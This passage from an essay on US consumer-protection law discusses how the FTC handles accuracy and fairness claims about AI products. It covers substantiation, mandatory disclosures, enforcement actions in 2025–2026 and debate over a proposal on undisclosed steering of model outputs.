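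Strict rules can also suppress claims that are useful and probably true. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of breakfast cereal advertisements with health information. They set off competition that improved public knowledge of food, and would have done little harm if the information had been wrong. The substantiation policy can allow such claims, since it weighs the benefit of a true claim against the harm of a false one. Under the same policy, a company whose software summarises hospital records needs much stronger evidence.

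Ferguson's reasoning gives companies less reason to be vague. If a company must support every reasonable reading of "zero bias", it does better to define the term. It could advertise, for example, that "in our October test, the false match rate was between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent in each of six groups". That is easier to support and more useful to a buyer. But his argument applies only to claims that are ambiguous but objective, and not to one like "We care about fairness", which no test could contradict.

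Regulators can deal with that kind of statement by requiring specific disclosures. The Workado and Pieces settlements do this, but each binds only one company. Pieces has to tell hospitals about possible harms whether or not it advertises its accuracy, but Workado could avoid describing its evidence by making no claims. An industry-wide rule can require disclosure even from companies that make no claims, as nutrition labeling rules do for food. For catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework whether or not they advertise safety, and it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks. No federal rule requires every seller of face recognition to publish error rates for each group.

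One weakness of compulsory figures is that companies will improve whatever number the rule names. New York's impact ratios show how little a required figure may reveal and how easily companies can avoid publishing it. A disclosure rule therefore needs someone to choose a sensible measure and someone to check which companies it covers. Even so, a published error rate is more useful than a slogan because critics can try to refute it.

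### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC kept bringing these cases after the administration changed in January 2025. Its new leadership brought the Workado complaint on much the same theory as the IntelliVision one. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*, reported that the agency was also investigating the leading developers.

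The FTC has retreated in another case. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That case was mainly about what customers might do with the tool, so setting the order aside is weak evidence that the FTC has become more tolerant of companies that exaggerate their own products' accuracy.

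In July 2026, the FTC proposed a new use of the law on deception. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws such as Colorado's risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the concern is with changes developers don't disclose. Under the proposal, a developer that adjusted a model to reduce differences between groups might have to tell its users.

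Asking companies to tell users when they steer a model's answers is reasonable, and would help anyone trying to check a fairness claim. The reasoning behind the proposal is more doubtful. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes the FTC as assuming that because companies market their models as helpful, users expect the most accurate answers possible, so any undisclosed steering is deceptive. This would treat "helpful", a very vague word, as a promise of accuracy.

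Techdirt objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The IntelliVision case is less open to either objection because the FTC could quote the company's own words and compare them with published test results. To apply the new theory, the FTC would first have to decide which answers were accurate, often on questions that no agency like NIST has a test for.
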